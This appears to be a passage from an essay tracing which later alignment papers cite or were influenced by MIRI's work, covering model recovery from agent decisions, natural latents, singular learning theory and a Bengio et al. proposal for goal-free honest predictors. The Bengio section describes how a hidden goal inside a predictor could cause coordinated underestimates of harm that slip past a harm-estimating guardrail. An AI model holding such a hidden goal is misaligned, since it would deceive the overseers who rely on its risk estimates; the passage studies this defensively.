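Anyone who knew three of the four cure rates could calculate the agent's estimate of the fourth from the point where it switched. Richens and Everitt's method repeats this step until it has recovered the whole model. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its reward, so it doesn't cover agents whose actions have long chains of consequences.

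The recovered model will use some set of concepts, and natural latents and condensation address how to translate them. MIRI's diamond problem leads to much the same question, but a reader of the survey can reach that question from the theory of causal models without having heard of the problem.

Levine wrote the survey to recruit mathematicians, so it had to cover many topics. His citations are good evidence that some of MIRI's problems still interest people outside the institute, but they are not evidence that the researchers who developed natural latents or SLT used MIRI's theorems.

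### Three more papers that cite the target works

Appel and Kosoy cite the shorter 2017 presentation of logical induction, so a search for the exact title *Logical Induction* would miss the citation. Kosoy and Pathak's citation of *Embedded Agency* is a problem link from a researcher who already knew MIRI's programme well.

Bengio and colleagues list *Embedded Agency* too, but what they use it for has not been established. Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues propose a system that makes honest predictions without having goals. They worry that ordinary training can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Their proposed method has three stages:

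1. Software labels most of the text in the training data as claims that particular people made. If someone writes that they want to survive, the system treats this as evidence about the writer and not as a goal to adopt.
2. Training teaches the system to estimate how likely statements are, given the data. It never rewards a prediction for what happens after people read it.
3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the system's own predictions to estimate the risk of harm. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the guardrail withholds it.

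Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would be rare because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. For instance, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single hidden goal could cause all 20 errors, so they would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training method never directly rewards such a goal. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but only under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are to begin with.

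The problem of implicit agency closely resembles subsystem alignment in *Embedded Agency*. Another similarity is that the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, which can change what it is trying to predict. For example, a forecast of a fuel shortage might cause panic buying that leads to the shortage. Either similarity would be a good reason to cite Demski and Garrabrant, but neither shows that Bengio and colleagues took the problem from them.

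### Influence without a citation

Wentworth and Lorell cite only five sources, so the absence of MIRI's work is weak evidence that it had no influence on them. They cite Quine for the philosophical problem, three sources for signs that neural networks form similar or recognisable concepts, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the diagrams in their proofs. They measure error with Shannon's entropy but cite neither Shannon nor their own earlier work. Their contact details link to their accounts on LessWrong, where MIRI's researchers also posted.

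Programmes also differ in how often they cite forum posts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite nine posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among about 120 references, while Dalrymple and colleagues cite two among more than 200. Four of the seven MIRI-linked works cited in the SLT paper are forum posts, so without them the total would be three. A low total may therefore reflect a preference for formal publications more than a lack of influence.

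Papers sometimes discuss a researcher's idea without citing that researcher's work. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name Wentworth when they suggest that the algorithms neural networks learn may reflect real features of the world, but they cite a critique of his ideas by Chan, Lang and Jenner and none of his own writings.

Newer programmes also cite one another. Dalrymple and colleagues cite two books by Watanabe as steps towards a theory for predicting how a network will behave in untested situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Solomonoff's theory and Crutchfield's work on computational mechanics for the view that the most concise description of a process is often an algorithm. The SLT paper and MIRI's 2014 agenda both draw on Solomonoff, but this does not establish a link between them, because the researchers could have found his work independently.

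A more likely reason the paper cites Crutchfield is that one of its authors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had urged researchers in both singular learning theory and computational mechanics to apply their work to alignment.
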